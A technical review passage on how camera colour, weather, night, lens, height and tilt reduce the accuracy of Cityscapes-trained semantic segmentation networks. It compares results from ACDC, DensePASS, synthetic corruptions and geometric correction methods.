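Removing the average of a channel may also remove information about what is in the picture. *Domain Generalization for Semantic Segmentation* (Schwonberg and Gottschalk, 2025), a survey of more than 40 methods, reports that work on a network called IBN-Net found instance normalisation useful in the early layers, where it removes differences in style such as colour and lighting, but harmful in the deeper layers, where batch normalisation preserves the content better. IBN-Net therefore uses both.

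After instance normalisation all channels have the same mean and spread, but some may still rise and fall together. In warm evening light, for example, several channels that respond to reddish surfaces may all be high in the same places. According to Schwonberg and Gottschalk, several studies found that these correlations carry information about style. Whitening removes them. Let F be a table of one image's normalised features, with a row for each channel and a column for each of N positions. The correlations are the off-diagonal entries of

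Σ = F · Fᵀ / N

and whitening replaces F with Σ^(−1/2) · F, whose channels are uncorrelated. A method can also get close to this by adding a penalty to the training loss for every off-diagonal entry that differs from zero.

Removing every correlation also removes useful ones, since channels that respond to parts of the same object should activate together. Selective whitening is designed to keep these. It changes the colours of a training image, computes Σ before and after, and penalises only the entries that changed a lot. A related method decorrelates the 30% of features most sensitive to style, and another arranges the channels so that those belonging to the same class stay correlated. The survey describes a shift from such methods towards large pretrained backbones.

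Randomly varying the colours of the training images is a simpler way to pursue the same aim, and its effect gives a rough idea of how much colour matters on real footage. Cygert, Wróblewski and colleagues (2021), in *Closer Look at the Uncertainty Estimation in Semantic Segmentation under Distributional Shift*, trained a network on Cityscapes with and without random changes of brightness, contrast and hue. The changes barely affected its Cityscapes score (74.1% without them, 74.4% with them), but raised its BDD100K score from 42.8% to 49.1%. This gain recovers 6.3 of the 31.3 points that the network lost between Cityscapes and BDD100K when trained without the changes. Colour's share of the drop could be larger, since random changes cover only some of the differences between two cameras, or smaller, since varied colours also push a network to rely more on shape, which helps with other differences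 too.

### Eight networks on altered Cityscapes images

BDD100K images differ from Cityscapes images in country, camera and weather as well as colour. Leipnitz and colleagues kept everything else constant by altering copies of the 500 Cityscapes validation images. They downloaded eight published networks trained on Cityscapes and ran them on these copies without further training.

| Network | Test mIoU (%) | Validation mIoU (%) | Treatment of input values |
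|---|---|---|---|
| DeepLabv3+ | 82.1 | 78.7 | scaled to between −1 and 1 |
| PSPNet | 81.2 | 77.0 | fixed value subtracted per channel |
| TuSimple-DUC | 77.6 | 83.7 | fixed value subtracted per channel |
| RefineNet | 73.6 | 75.3 | none |
| LRR | 71.9 | 72.5 | fixed value subtracted per channel |
| ICNet | 69.5 | 67.7 | fixed value subtracted per channel |
| ESPNet | 60.3 | 59.1 | Cityscapes mean and standard deviation |
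| ENet | 58.3 | 53.5 | none |

The test scores are official, but Leipnitz and colleagues measured the validation scores themselves. For PSPNet and ICNet, they had to use other programmers' reimplementations. TuSimple-DUC scored six points higher on the validation images than on the test images. A gap this large suggests that its published weights had been trained partly on the validation images, though Leipnitz and colleagues do not discuss this.

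The study made three kinds of change, each in several steps:

- **Brightness:** R′ = max(min(R + b, 255), 0), with b from −50 to 50, and the same for green and blue.
- **Contrast:** R′ = min(c · R, 255), with c set to 0.5, 0.7, 1, 1.4 or 2. The published formula has max in place of min, which must be a misprint, because it would turn every ordinary pixel white.
- **Saturation:** s′ = max(min(s + d, 255), 0), with d from −40 to 40. Saturation is how far a colour is from grey, here s = 255 · (max − min) / max, taken over the pixel's three colour values.

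Leipnitz and colleagues conclude that changing saturation lowered scores the most. Scores fell quickly with both stronger and weaker colours, though least for DeepLabv3+ and RefineNet. Darkening the images drastically lowered the scores of all eight networks, while brightening them had little effect except on ICNet. Changing contrast had the least effect, and only the largest contrast factor clearly lowered scores, probably because it turned many pixels pure white.

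The results appear only as curves, so the exact drops are not available. The brightness scale extends down to 20% mIoU, while the saturation scale stops at 40%. The lowest scores therefore seem to come from darkening, although both raising and lowering saturation reduced scores.

The three changes are also not fully separate, because changing brightness can change saturation too. The average Cityscapes colour, with red at 73, green at 83 and blue at 72, has a saturation of about 32. A saturation change of −40 turns it grey, and +40 more than doubles its saturation. Subtracting 50 from all three channels leaves 23, 33 and 22, which has a saturation of about 82, so the strongest darkening raises this colour's saturation more than the strongest saturation change does. Adding 50 lowers it only to about 20. Multiplying all three channels by the same factor leaves saturation unchanged, as long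 as no value reaches 255. This could be part of the reason why darkening hurt so much more than brightening, and why contrast hurt so little. Leipnitz and colleagues explain the effect of darkening more simply, saying that many objects in these dark images turn black and merge.

For a user with an ordinary camera, the contrast test is probably the best guide to how a wrong exposure affects the networks. If pixel values follow a power curve, halving the light multiplies them by 0.73 and doubling it multiplies them by 1.37, close to the study's contrast factors of 0.7 and 1.4. The networks performed well under changes of that size.

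In a second test, the team ran the networks on four photographs from a different camera. The scenes resembled Cityscapes and contained only familiar classes, but the images were somewhat brighter. The photographs had no ground-truth labels, so the team judged the results by eye. DeepLabv3+ looked best, with nearly perfect outlines, though it mixed up vegetation, terrain and sidewalk on a stretch of grass. RefineNet came second, with more obvious errors of the same kind. The other networks often made basic mistakes, such as labelling various parts of the image as building, and ESPNet and ENet did worst.

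The altered images keep the same scenes, labels and viewpoint, so any drop in score comes from the change in pixel values alone. They can't be used to measure how much of the drop on real footage comes from colour, because real cameras change several properties at once and none adds a constant to the saturation of every pixel. The four photographs are too few to rank networks by, and they have no labels from which to compute a drop.

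The study also does not explain why some networks held up better. DeepLabv3+ and RefineNet preprocess their input differently and have very different designs, and Leipnitz and colleagues found no link between preprocessing and robustness. That is consistent with the fact that a network's first layer can compensate for any fixed preprocessing. They suspect that the networks had learned the typical colours of objects more than their structure. The results are compatible with this explanation, but the study did not test it. All eight networks also date from 2018 or earlier, so their sensitivity is weak evidence about current models.

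### Sun and shadow

Cordts and colleagues tested the effect of real light by comparing seasons within Cityscapes. Their network scored about four points higher on images from late in the year and on images from cold days than on the whole test set, which they attribute to softer light under cloud.

Because the team tuned the tone curve for each image, it had probably evened out much of the difference in overall brightness between sunny and cloudy days. Differences in light within each image remained. On a sunny day, asphalt in shadow may receive only a fifth or a tenth of the light on the asphalt beside it, so the same surface appears at two very different exposures in one photograph. No single shift or scale can make both match the training images, because a correction that brightens the shaded part overexposes the sunlit part. The edge of the shadow also looks like a boundary between two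 objects, a problem seen again in footage from a Sydney campus.

The seasonal effect may have causes other than light. Late in the year, trees have fewer leaves and hide less of what is behind them, and there may be fewer cyclists. The check still shows that clear, sunny weather is not the easiest case for a Cityscapes model.

### Fog, rain, snow and night

The makers of Cityscapes avoided darkness and heavy weather, so tests of both rely on other datasets, above all ACDC. Sakaridis, Wang and colleagues (2021) recorded ACDC in Switzerland with a GoPro camera. They collected 4,006 images, split about equally between fog, night, rain and snow, and kept only footage in which the condition was intense. No recording combines two conditions. Each image has a partner that shows the same place in clear daylight, which the team found by driving every route again and matching the GPS tracks of the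 two drives.

Parts of a dark or foggy photograph may be impossible to make out, and annotators of other datasets often guess at them or leave them unlabelled. The ACDC annotators used the clear partner image and the original video to label these parts too, and marked the unclear regions in a separate mask. The standard score counts those regions in full, so a network loses points for failing to recognise things that a person could not see in the image either.

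The mask makes it possible to estimate this loss. Sakaridis and colleagues scored a DeepLabv3+ that received credit for marking exactly the unclear regions as unclear. Compared with its ordinary score, it gained 7.9 points at night, 4.4 in fog and 1.5 in both rain and snow. (The networks' own confidence was a poor guide to where these regions were.)

ACDC uses the same 19 classes as Cityscapes, so a Cityscapes model can be scored on it directly. The results on the test images, in mIoU (%), were as follows:

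| Trained on Cityscapes | Fog | Night | Rain | Snow | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RefineNet | 46.4 | 29.0 | 52.6 | 43.3 | 43.7 |
| DeepLabv3+ | 45.7 | 25.0 | 50.0 | 42.0 | 41.6 |
| DeepLabv2 | 33.5 | 30.1 | 44.5 | 40.2 | 38.0 |
| HRNet | 38.4 | 20.6 | 44.8 | 35.1 | 35.3 |
| DANet | 34.7 | 19.1 | 41.5 | 33.3 | 33.1 |

Every network performed worst at night and best in rain. A high score on Cityscapes did not guarantee good results on ACDC. HRNet scored 80.4% on Cityscapes and DeepLabv2 only 65.1%, but DeepLabv2 did better on ACDC overall.

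Sakaridis and colleagues also trained networks on ACDC's own labels, which provides a local reference. For HRNet, the drop from 80.4% splits like this:

| Condition | Trained on Cityscapes (%) | Trained on ACDC (%) | Recovered (points) | Remainder (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fog | 38.4 | 74.7 | 36.3 | 5.7 |
| Night | 20.6 | 65.3 | 44.7 | 15.1 |
| Rain | 44.8 | 77.7 | 32.9 | 2.7 |
| Snow | 35.1 | 76.3 | 41.2 | 4.1 |

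On ACDC, the local reference recovered about three quarters of the drop at night and more than 85% in the other conditions, compared with less than half in Taipei. The images were therefore much more readable than the first scores suggest, and the network did badly mainly because it had not learned what streets look like in such conditions. A single network can learn both datasets, since an HRNet trained on them together scored 81.2% on Cityscapes and 74.8% on ACDC, practically as well as two separate models.

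Training on fog images greatly improved the segmentation of large, simple surfaces. In fog, the DeepLabv2 trained on Cityscapes reached an IoU of only 31.3% for sky and 26.8% for building, while the same network trained on fog images reached 96.7% and 81.2%. Other difficulties remained even when a DeepLabv3+ was trained separately for each condition. Its scores for road and sidewalk were lowest in snow, which covers both in white. Its scores for sky, buildings and vegetation were lowest at night, and those for people, riders and bicycles were lowest in fog, probably because fog reduces the contrast of small, distant objects.

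Most methods that adapt a Cityscapes network to unlabelled ACDC images improved it only slightly. The exception was FDA, which gives the training images the broad colour and brightness patterns of the new ones. It raised DeepLabv2's score by 6.0 to 8.8 points across the four conditions, while training on labelled ACDC images raised it by 13.1 to 18.7. The overall look of the images again seems to account for a sizeable part of the avoidable loss, but FDA's gain also includes the effect of a round of training on the network's own predictions.

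### How much of the drop is weather

ACDC's labelled clear-weather images help to separate the effect of bad weather from the effects of camera and route. In *Cityscape-Adverse*, Suryanto, Adiputra and colleagues (2024) tested six Cityscapes-trained networks on ACDC's validation images, including those taken in clear weather. The six averaged 78.8% on Cityscapes, 60.6% on the clear ACDC images and 47.9% over the four bad conditions, so 18 of the 31 points lost between Cityscapes and the bad conditions were already lost on the clear images.

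Cityscapes and the clear ACDC images differ in more than the camera, although Sakaridis and colleagues regard it as the only difference because both sets come from central Europe. ACDC includes highways and rural roads, while Cityscapes shows busy inner-city streets chosen by hand, and different people labelled the two sets. But the camera probably plays a part. A DeepLabv3+ trained only on ACDC's night images scored 58.5% in fog, 55.6% in rain and 49.6% in snow. The version trained on Cityscapes scored 45.7%, 50.0% and 42.0%, although it was trained on several times as many images, all in daylight. Training on night images does little to prepare a model for fog itself, so the advantage may have come from training with ACDC's camera, roads and labelling habits.

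On the ACDC validation images, the six networks averaged 67.3% in fog, better than in clear weather. Fog can hardly make segmentation easier, so the two sets of images must differ in other ways, such as how many rare or distant objects they contain. Each condition has only about 100 validation images, so the choice of scenes can affect scores more than the weather does. Differences of a few points between conditions therefore mean little, but the scores at night are too low to be explained by the choice of scenes.

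In the 2021 comparison, HRNet scored highest, with 75.0% over all conditions after training on ACDC's labels. Of the six networks from 2024, which were trained only on Cityscapes, SETR scored highest, with an average of 55.5% over the four conditions. Both figures understate what is possible now, because newer pretrained backbones perform better in unfamiliar conditions.

Real driving also combines conditions that ACDC separates. *BTSeg* (2023) describes the ACG test set as 922 images drawn from WildDash, BDD100K and two fog collections, including combinations such as rain at night. The Indian research institute IIIT offers IDD-AW, which has labelled images of rain, fog, snow and low light on Indian roads, along with near-infrared images.

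### Bad weather made by software

Images of real bad weather are slow to collect and label, so several teams have added simulated bad weather to Cityscapes images. The original labels still apply, and the camera and streets stay the same.

Suryanto and colleagues used an image generator that edits photographs according to written instructions, such as changing the weather to rainy. They made eight versions of the 500 validation images, covering spring, autumn, snow, rain, fog, sun, night and dawn. People then removed images in which the editing had invalidated the labels, including one where a flower garden had replaced the road and others where pedestrians had disappeared into mist. The reviewers kept between 93% and 100% of the images in each version.

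The same six networks provide a comparison between edited and real weather. The figures are their average mIoU (%):

| Condition | Edited Cityscapes | Real ACDC |
|---|---|---|
| Clear (unedited) | 78.8 | 60.6 |
| Fog | 69.0 | 67.3 |
| Rain | 66.3 | 52.8 |
| Snow | 41.8 | 49.1 |
| Night | 61.7 | 22.6 |

The edited images do not predict the size of the drop. Snow is the hardest condition in the edited images, but night is by far the hardest in real ones. Night scores are also 39 points higher on the edited images than on real ones. An edited night scene starts from a well-exposed daytime photograph, so it may keep detail that a real camera loses in the dark, and it probably lacks real sensor noise and blur. Edited snow may be too hard because the generator covers surfaces with snow while their labels stay the same. The IoU for terrain fell from 64.8% to 5.4%.

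However, the networks rank in nearly the same order on edited images as on real ones. Averaged over the four conditions, the order on edited images was SETR, Mask2Former, SegFormer, ICNet, DDRNet, DeepLabV3+. On real ACDC images, only the last two changed places. The order by ordinary Cityscapes score was very different, with DDRNet second and DeepLabV3+ third. On a scale where 1 means identical order and 0 means no relation, the agreement with ACDC is 0.94 for edited images and −0.09 for ordinary Cityscapes scores. The comparison covers only six networks, and much of the agreement comes from the three transformers beating the three older convolutional designs in both tests. Still, someone choosing between these networks for bad weather would have learned more from the edited images than from ordinary Cityscapes scores.

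Images edited to look sunny caused an average drop of 23.2 points, more than those edited to look like night or rain. The direction matches the seasonal check, but the drop is suspiciously large. The editing probably also made the colours unnaturally strong, and the IoU for sky alone fell from 94.9% to 68.1%.

An older and easier approach applies fixed distortions to the image, such as noise, blur, artificial fog or stronger compression. In *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*, Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025) applied 15 of these at medium strength to the Cityscapes validation images. They tested many Cityscapes models, from UNet (2015) to InternImage, and measured how well the scores correlated with those on ACDC, where a correlation of 1 would mean that the two sets of scores lie on a straight line.

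| Artificial change | Real condition | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Average of all 15 | All of ACDC | 0.759 |
| Snow | Snow | 0.867 |
| Frost | Fog | 0.680 |
| Fog | Fog | 0.349 |
| Brightness | Night | 0.270 |

Agnihotri and colleagues conclude that artificial corruptions can reliably replace photographs of real bad weather, but their figures only partly support this. The squared correlation, which is the share of the variation in one score that the other accounts for, is 58% for the average of all corruptions, 12% for fog and 7% for night. The set of networks tested also ranges from very weak to very strong, which tends to raise the overall figure because better networks usually score higher on any images. The corruptions would be less helpful for choosing between two good networks. *SemSegBench & DetecBench* (2025) reports the same pattern, but it draws on the same set of tests, so it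 is not independent confirmation.

The result for night is poor because the standard brightness corruption makes images lighter, and Leipnitz and colleagues had already found that most networks barely react to lightening. Darkening would be a more natural substitute, but the edited night scenes suggest that even a convincing dark version of a daytime photograph is much easier for a model than a real night photograph. A Cityscapes model intended for use after dark therefore needs to be tested on real night footage.

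## Camera position, lens and resolution

A new camera may have a wider lens than the Cityscapes camera or sit at a different height. Even in ideal light, this changes a car's size, shape and position in the image. A user can calculate these changes from a few measurements of the camera before running a model.

### From metres to pixels

In a camera without lens distortion, the height of an object in the image is

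h = f · H / Z

where H is the object's real height, Z is its distance in the viewing direction and f is the focal length, expressed in pixels. The focal length follows from the image width W and the horizontal field of view θ:

f = (W/2) / tan(θ/2)

Cheng and Elder, in *VCSeg*, give the focal length of the Cityscapes camera as 2,262 pixels horizontally and 2,252 vertically, with a horizontal field of view of 48.7°. A 1.7 m person standing 20 m away is therefore 2,252 × 1.7 / 20 = 191 pixels tall. A camera that spreads 100° over 1,928 pixels has a focal length of 809 pixels, and the same person is 69 pixels tall. In Cityscapes, a person that size would be 56 m away, so the wider lens makes objects look about 2.8 times farther away. The KITTI camera, with a focal length of 721 pixels, makes them look 3.1 times farther away.

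### What resizing and cropping repair

A user can undo this change of scale by cropping the wide image to the middle 732 pixels of its width, which cover the same 48.7° as a Cityscapes image, and enlarging the crop 2.8 times. The person is then as tall as in Cityscapes. Resizing the whole image from 1,928 pixels wide to the Cityscapes width of 2,048 leaves the person only 73 pixels tall.

Enlarging an image doesn't restore detail, so the person still has only 69 rows of real information, spread over 191. The half-size FCN-8s that Cordts and colleagues ran on CamVid and KITTI gives an idea of how much lost detail lowers accuracy. On Cityscapes, where its training and test images had the same scale, it scored 3.4 points lower in mIoU than the full-size version, and 8.1 points lower on a second measure that gives small, distant people and vehicles as much weight as large, close ones. Some of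 the loss is unavoidable at low resolution. Even the correct labels score only 97.2% after being shrunk to half size and enlarged again, and 95.2% after being shrunk to a quarter.

Cropping also throws away half the field of view. Enlarging the wide image to about 5,400 pixels across and processing it in tiles would keep the sides, but objects there have the wrong shape. A flat image stretches a small object at an angle θ from the centre by 1/cos²θ in width and 1/cos θ in height. An object is therefore 10% too wide for its height at the edge of a Cityscapes image, and 56% too wide at the edge of an image with a 100° field of view.

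### Height and tilt

On flat ground, a level camera at height c shows a point on the road at distance Z

y = f · c / Z

pixels below the horizon. The focal length scales y and the height of a person by the same factor, so no amount of zooming changes where the horizon crosses the person's body. Only the height of the camera does.

Cheng and Elder list the camera height as 1.21 m for Cityscapes and 1.65 m for KITTI. Bormans (2018), in *Deep segmentation of the drivable path of a self-driving vehicle*, worked with a shuttle whose camera sat at 0.8 m. For Google Street View, *UrbanVGGT* (2026), a study that measures sidewalk widths in photographs, assumes 2.5 m. Among five heights between 2 and 3 m, this value gave the smallest average error in width. With the Cityscapes lens at each of these heights, a 1.7 m person 20 m away would appear as follows:

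| Camera height | Feet | Top of the head |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 m (shuttle) | 90 pixels below the horizon | 101 pixels above |
| 1.21 m (Cityscapes) | 136 pixels below | 55 pixels above |
| 1.65 m (KITTI) | 186 pixels below | 6 pixels above |
| 2.5 m (Street View) | 282 pixels below | 90 pixels below |

Most adults in the Cityscapes training images have their heads above the horizon, but a camera on the roof of a Street View car shows the whole person below it, against the road or sidewalk.

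Tilting the camera moves the horizon in the image. The Cityscapes camera points 2.4° downwards on average, which puts the horizon about 94 pixels above the optical centre. Each further degree shifts it by another 39 pixels. A user can correct a small tilt fairly well by cropping the top or bottom of the image. A full correction redraws the image as if the camera had turned. This works for any scene because turning a camera on the spot does not change which objects hide others. Raising the camera does change this, so redrawing a single image cannot fully correct for height.

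### Position as a cue

Because the Cityscapes camera always sat in the same place on the car, the position of a pixel says a lot about its class. Choi, Kim and Choo (2020), in *Cars Can't Fly up in the Sky*, divided the training images into three horizontal bands and counted the labels in each:

| Share of pixels (%) | Whole image | Upper band | Middle band | Lower band |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Road | 36.9 | 0.006 | 31.4 | 87.9 |
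| Building | 22.8 | 47.8 | 16.6 | 0.1 |
| Vegetation | 15.9 | 35.4 | 9.4 | 0.3 |
| Car | 7.0 | 0.6 | 17.4 | 2.2 |
| Sidewalk | 6.1 | 0.009 | 10.7 | 7.9 |

They also computed the entropy of the class, −Σ p log p, which measures how uncertain the class of a random pixel is. It was 1.84 for the whole image and averaged 1.26 once the band was known. This is equivalent to narrowing the choice from 6.3 equally likely classes to 3.5.

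Choi and colleagues built a module that directly uses this pattern. It averages a network's features along each row, reduces the rows to 16 bands and computes a factor between 0 and 1 for every feature in every band. Multiplying the features by these factors can, for instance, suppress signs of road near the top of the image. The module raised the scores of several networks on Cityscapes, so position adds information beyond what those networks already extracted from appearance. Networks without such a module can also detect position, for example from the sky above a pixel or from the padding that software adds around an image.

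The cue becomes misleading when the camera moves. Choi and colleagues randomly shifted the band numbers by up to two to keep the module from tying objects too tightly to their position. Two bands in a Cityscapes image are 128 pixels, equivalent to a tilt of about 3°, and self-collected footage can easily differ by more.

Position alone, however, is a poor guide to most classes. Cordts and colleagues got an mIoU of only about 10% by predicting the most common label at each pixel position. They got 21.3% by finding, for each test image, the training image whose labels best matched its own in very coarse form, and using that training image's full labels as the prediction. A network that scores 80% on Cityscapes must therefore rely mainly on image content. But predicting the most common label worked well for road, so a change of camera position probably reduces accuracy more for road and the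 adjacent sidewalk than for traffic signs.

### The pedestrian's viewpoint

For *Flying Guide Dog* (2021), Tan, Chen and colleagues built a small drone that leads blind people along the sidewalk by a string. Models trained on Cityscapes could hardly tell the sidewalk from the road in images taken from a pedestrian's viewpoint. The team suspected this was because the Cityscapes images were taken from behind a car's windscreen.

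The drone normally flies at 1.2 m, almost exactly the height of the Cityscapes camera, so height can't be the reason if the images were taken at that altitude. The surface under the camera is different, though. Road is eleven times as common as sidewalk in the lower band of a Cityscapes image, while a camera above a sidewalk sees more sidewalk than road there.

Tan and colleagues chose a small network, SegFormer-B0, trained on Mapillary Vistas instead of Cityscapes. Mapillary Vistas images come from many devices and viewpoints. The network was clearly better at separating the two surfaces, but the evidence is weak because the team compared only example images and gave no scores for them. Mapillary Vistas also has more images and covers more countries than Cityscapes, so the variety of viewpoints may not be the only reason for the improvement.

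*CAM-Seg* (2025) describes a similar weakness in a newer type of model that generates the label map piece by piece. After training on Cityscapes, the model was slightly less accurate on a dataset with different camera angles than on the other test sets, and it confused large structures such as buildings and roads. The street layouts in that dataset also differed.

### Side-facing cameras in Sydney

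*Adapting Semantic Segmentation Models for Changes in Illumination and Camera Perspective* (Zhou, Zyner and colleagues, 2018) studies camera angles because the team wanted cameras to cover 180° around the front of their electric car. They replaced a single forward camera, which covered 56°, with three 100° cameras. The middle one points 15° downwards, and the other two point 40° to the left and right. The team labelled 40 images from each new camera, taken around the University of Sydney campus. Many of the images have harsh shadows or overexposed areas.

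The team used ENet, a fast but fairly weak network, and merged the Cityscapes classes into 12. Trained only on Cityscapes, ENet scored 66.8% on Cityscapes validation images and 26.5% on images from the new front camera. The share of correctly labelled pixels also fell, from 90.9% to 61.0%, so the network was mislabelling large surfaces as well as small objects.

This 40-point drop combines the effects of a new lens, a steep tilt, summer light, another country and another team's labels. When the team fine-tuned the network on about 170 older images from the same surroundings, taken with the 56° camera in mostly cloudy weather, the score on the new front images rose to 42.2%, which closed about two fifths of the gap. The network could learn the local streets and labelling habits from those older images, but not the new lens or the summer shadows. Much of the remaining gap probably comes from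 the lens, tilt and light, along with the small number of local labels.

The team tried to account for the change in lighting by randomly brightening and darkening the training images. With the best of ten settings, the Cityscapes network gained 6.1 points on the new front images. But the team chose that setting using the same 40 images on which it reported the gain, and the average gain across all ten was only 2.5 points.

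Zhou and colleagues skewed the training images, stretching the left or right edge to imitate a camera turned to that side. This raised mIoU by 5.7 points on the left camera and 3.6 on the right, but did little for the front camera. Moderate skews, between 20° and 50°, worked best. All three cameras are the same type and are mounted on the same car, so location and colour processing cannot explain why the skew helped mainly the side cameras. This is good evidence that perspective causes some of the errors.

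Before the change, the network recognised vehicles less reliably in the side images than in the front ones. Afterwards, it recognised them as reliably in the left images as in the front ones. The gain was less clear on the right, possibly because Australians drive on the left and cars parked on the left are much closer to the camera. However, skewing can only stretch what a forward camera has already recorded. A camera with a 100° field of view, turned 40° to the left, covers the area from 90° left to 10° right. The old camera covered only 28° to either side, so its images never showed the flank of a car right beside the vehicle.

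### Panoramas

The largest drops on record for a change of lens come from panoramas. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *DensePASS*, labelled 100 Street View panoramas from 25 cities with the 19 Cityscapes classes. Each shows the full 360° in an image of 2,048 × 400 pixels. They ran more than 15 networks trained on Cityscapes on these images, including the following:

| Network | Cityscapes (%) | Panoramas (%) | Drop (points) |
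|---|---|---|---|
| DeepLabV3+ (ResNet-101) | 80.9 | 32.5 | 48.4 |
| OCRNet (HRNet-W48) | 80.7 | 32.8 | 47.9 |
| DANet (ResNet-50) | 79.3 | 28.5 | 50.8 |
| FANet (ResNet-34) | 71.3 | 26.9 | 44.4 |
| ERFNet | 72.1 | 16.7 | 55.4 |

The difference in scale alone is a serious problem. This kind of panorama gives every degree of view the same width, here 5.7 pixels, compared with about 39 in the middle of a Cityscapes image. The person at 20 m therefore shrinks from 191 pixels tall to about 28. Straight kerbs also become curves, and the street appears twice, ahead of the car and behind it.

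But the panoramas were also taken in other cities, with a camera about twice as high, and processed by Google. The earlier tests on ordinary Street View photographs of Rome, Rio, Tokyo and Taipei share these differences, so comparing the two shows roughly how much the panoramic format itself lowers the score. On the 13 classes used in those tests, DANet averages 33.7% on the panoramas, while a network from the same year scored between 46% and 51% in the four cities. The format may therefore account for about 12 to 17 points of the drop, and place, camera height, processing and labels for most of the rest. This is only an estimate, because the networks and cities differ.

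Ma and colleagues also adapted three of the networks with 2,000 unlabelled panoramas. DANet's score rose from 28.5% to 39.8%, so at least 11 points of its drop were avoidable. Its IoU rose from 6.6% to 33.0% for person and from 8.3% to 24.6% for sidewalk. The study did not train a local reference on labelled panoramas, which would show how much more of the drop was avoidable.

### One change at a time on a Delft shuttle

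Bormans instead changed one factor in each experiment. The WEpod, a shuttle that drives in the Dutch cities of Delft and Wageningen, had greyscale images but few labels for them. Bormans therefore took SegNet, already trained on Cityscapes, and fine-tuned it on Oxford's RobotCar dataset and then on KITTI. The network had to find the path that the vehicle could drive on. Software derived the labels from lidar and the route actually driven, so they are rougher than hand-drawn ones.

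Without any corrections, the network's IoU for the drivable path was 24% on the shuttle's images. A network that had also trained on shuttle images reached 80%, on a different test set. Each of the following changes started again from the 24% version:

| Change | Effect on path IoU (points) |
|---|---|
| Shuttle images cropped at the top to raise the horizon | +7 |
| Images cropped to one aspect ratio before resizing | +9 |
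| All cameras cropped to the same field of view | +10 |
| Contrast adjusted (gamma correction) | +6 |
| Training images converted to greyscale | +1 |
| Order of the two training sets reversed | +18 |

The second change, cropping images before resizing them, keeps objects in proportion. SegNet took images of 480 × 360 pixels, and resizing a KITTI image of 1,242 × 375 pixels to fit without cropping makes every car about 2.5 times too tall for its width. The third change also matches the scale. Bormans measured how much of the scene each camera covers at a distance of 7 m, and cropped all images to the smallest width (8.57 m) and the smallest height (3.64 m) among the three cameras.

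Raising the horizon is the clearest test of the three, because the network and the scenes stayed the same. The height of a level camera doesn't change where the horizon appears in the image, so the shuttle's camera must have pointed upwards or had a different crop, although Bormans attributes the low horizon to the camera's low position. Raising the horizon therefore corrected for tilt or framing, but not for the 0.8 m mounting height.

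Reversing the order of training, so that the Oxford images came after the KITTI ones, helped more than any geometric correction. A network tends to forget its earlier training images, and the shuttle's images resemble Oxford's more than KITTI's. The resemblance is partly geometric, since KITTI images are much wider relative to their height.

The exact sizes of these effects are uncertain, because an earlier paper from the same project got different results. In *Influence of Domain Shift Factors on Deep Segmentation of the Drivable Path*, Bormans, Lindenbergh and Karimi Nejadasl ran several of the same experiments from a baseline of 31.1% and found only a minor effect of the horizon. Precision (the share of predicted path pixels that are correct) rose by 4.4 points while recall fell by 3.3. Since IoU = 1 / (1/precision + 1/recall − 1), this is a loss of about half a point, compared with a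 gain of 7 in the thesis. Reversing the training order added 4.7 points instead of 18, and greyscale training lost 23.9 points instead of gaining 1. The thesis also reports an impossible gain for obstacles, 63 points on a baseline of 38%. Given these inconsistencies, a gain of 7 to 10 points from a geometric correction is plausible but not established.

### Redrawing every image for a standard camera

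Cheng and Elder offer firmer evidence, because they corrected the geometry of five datasets and measured the effect on each. They trained SegNet to separate road from everything else, using four datasets at a time, and tested it on the fifth, whose camera was not used in the training data.

Their method redraws all images, in training and testing, as if one standard camera had taken them. This virtual camera is level, sits 1.38 m above the road and has a very wide field of view of 101°. The calculation goes through the road surface. For a level camera, a road point X metres to the side and Z metres ahead appears at x = f · X / Z and y = f · c / Z, measured from the centre of the horizon. Moving it from a camera with focal length f and height c to one with f′ and c′ therefore only requires two multiplications:

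x′ = (f′ / f) · x  and  y′ = (f′ · c′) / (f · c) · y

A further rotation corrects for cameras that are not level. No real camera fills the whole virtual image, so the method fills the gaps by extending the colours at the image border outwards, along lines from the vanishing point where the edges of the road meet. Filling the gaps with black instead lowered the final average by 13.4 points.

A second correction deals with movement from image to image, as when a car turns or a driver remounts a dashcam. The software estimates the vanishing point in each image and rotates the view to match. These are the IoU scores for road:

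| Test dataset | Uncorrected (%) | Standard camera (%) | With correction per image (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CamVid | 57.5 | 73.6 | 73.9 |
| Cityscapes | 65.7 | 73.5 | 76.9 |
| KITTI | 52.9 | 71.5 | 80.6 |
| Qian (Toronto dashcam) | 29.6 | 43.7 | 56.8 |
| Toronto-2020 (dashcam) | 34.2 | 49.0 | 67.5 |
| Average | 48.0 | 62.3 | 71.1 |

(Cheng and Elder give the first average as 50.1%, which doesn't match their five scores.) The streets, weather and labels are the same in all three columns, so the gain of 23 points comes from geometry alone. Correcting each image separately helped most on the two dashcam datasets, where drivers had repeatedly repositioned the cameras. A single calibration at the start is therefore not enough for a removable dashcam.

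Position is a strong cue for road as long as the camera's direction is known. Cheng and Elder also averaged the road labels of the training datasets into a map of where road usually lies relative to the vanishing point, and used that map as the prediction. It scored 63.9%, well above the uncorrected network, without considering the road's colour or texture.

Cheng and Elder also took newer networks trained only on Cityscapes and ran them unchanged on the other four datasets. The best, a version of GALDNet, scored 78.7% for road on CamVid, 68.0% on Qian, 65.8% on KITTI and 37.2% on Toronto-2020. They attribute the low scores on KITTI and Toronto-2020 to wider fields of view, 81.5° and 66.8° respectively. But this can't be the whole explanation, since KITTI has the wider field of view and a much higher score. Toronto-2020 also includes wet and snowy roads and cameras that moved between drives.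 Their corrected SegNet averaged 69.7% on these four datasets against GALDNet's 62.4%, though it had the advantage of being trained on four datasets instead of one.

The method has two limits for users of a full 19-class model. Finding the lines that lead to the vanishing point took more than six seconds per image, and the height correction is exact only for a flat road. Converting the shuttle's view from a camera height of 0.8 m to the 1.21 m of Cityscapes stretches everything vertically by 50%, which puts the road in the right place but makes people too tall. For people, vehicles and signs, it is safer to correct only the focal length and tilt.

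### Moving only the camera

Newer work can shift the camera artificially and leave everything else unchanged. *Towards Viewpoint-Robust End-to-End Autonomous Driving with 3D Foundation Model Priors* (2026) changes the camera's pitch, height or position along the car to test models that plan a car's path directly from camera images. Features from a network that had learned the three-dimensional structure of scenes made a planner more robust to changes in pitch and height, but helped less when the camera moved one metre along the direction of travel.

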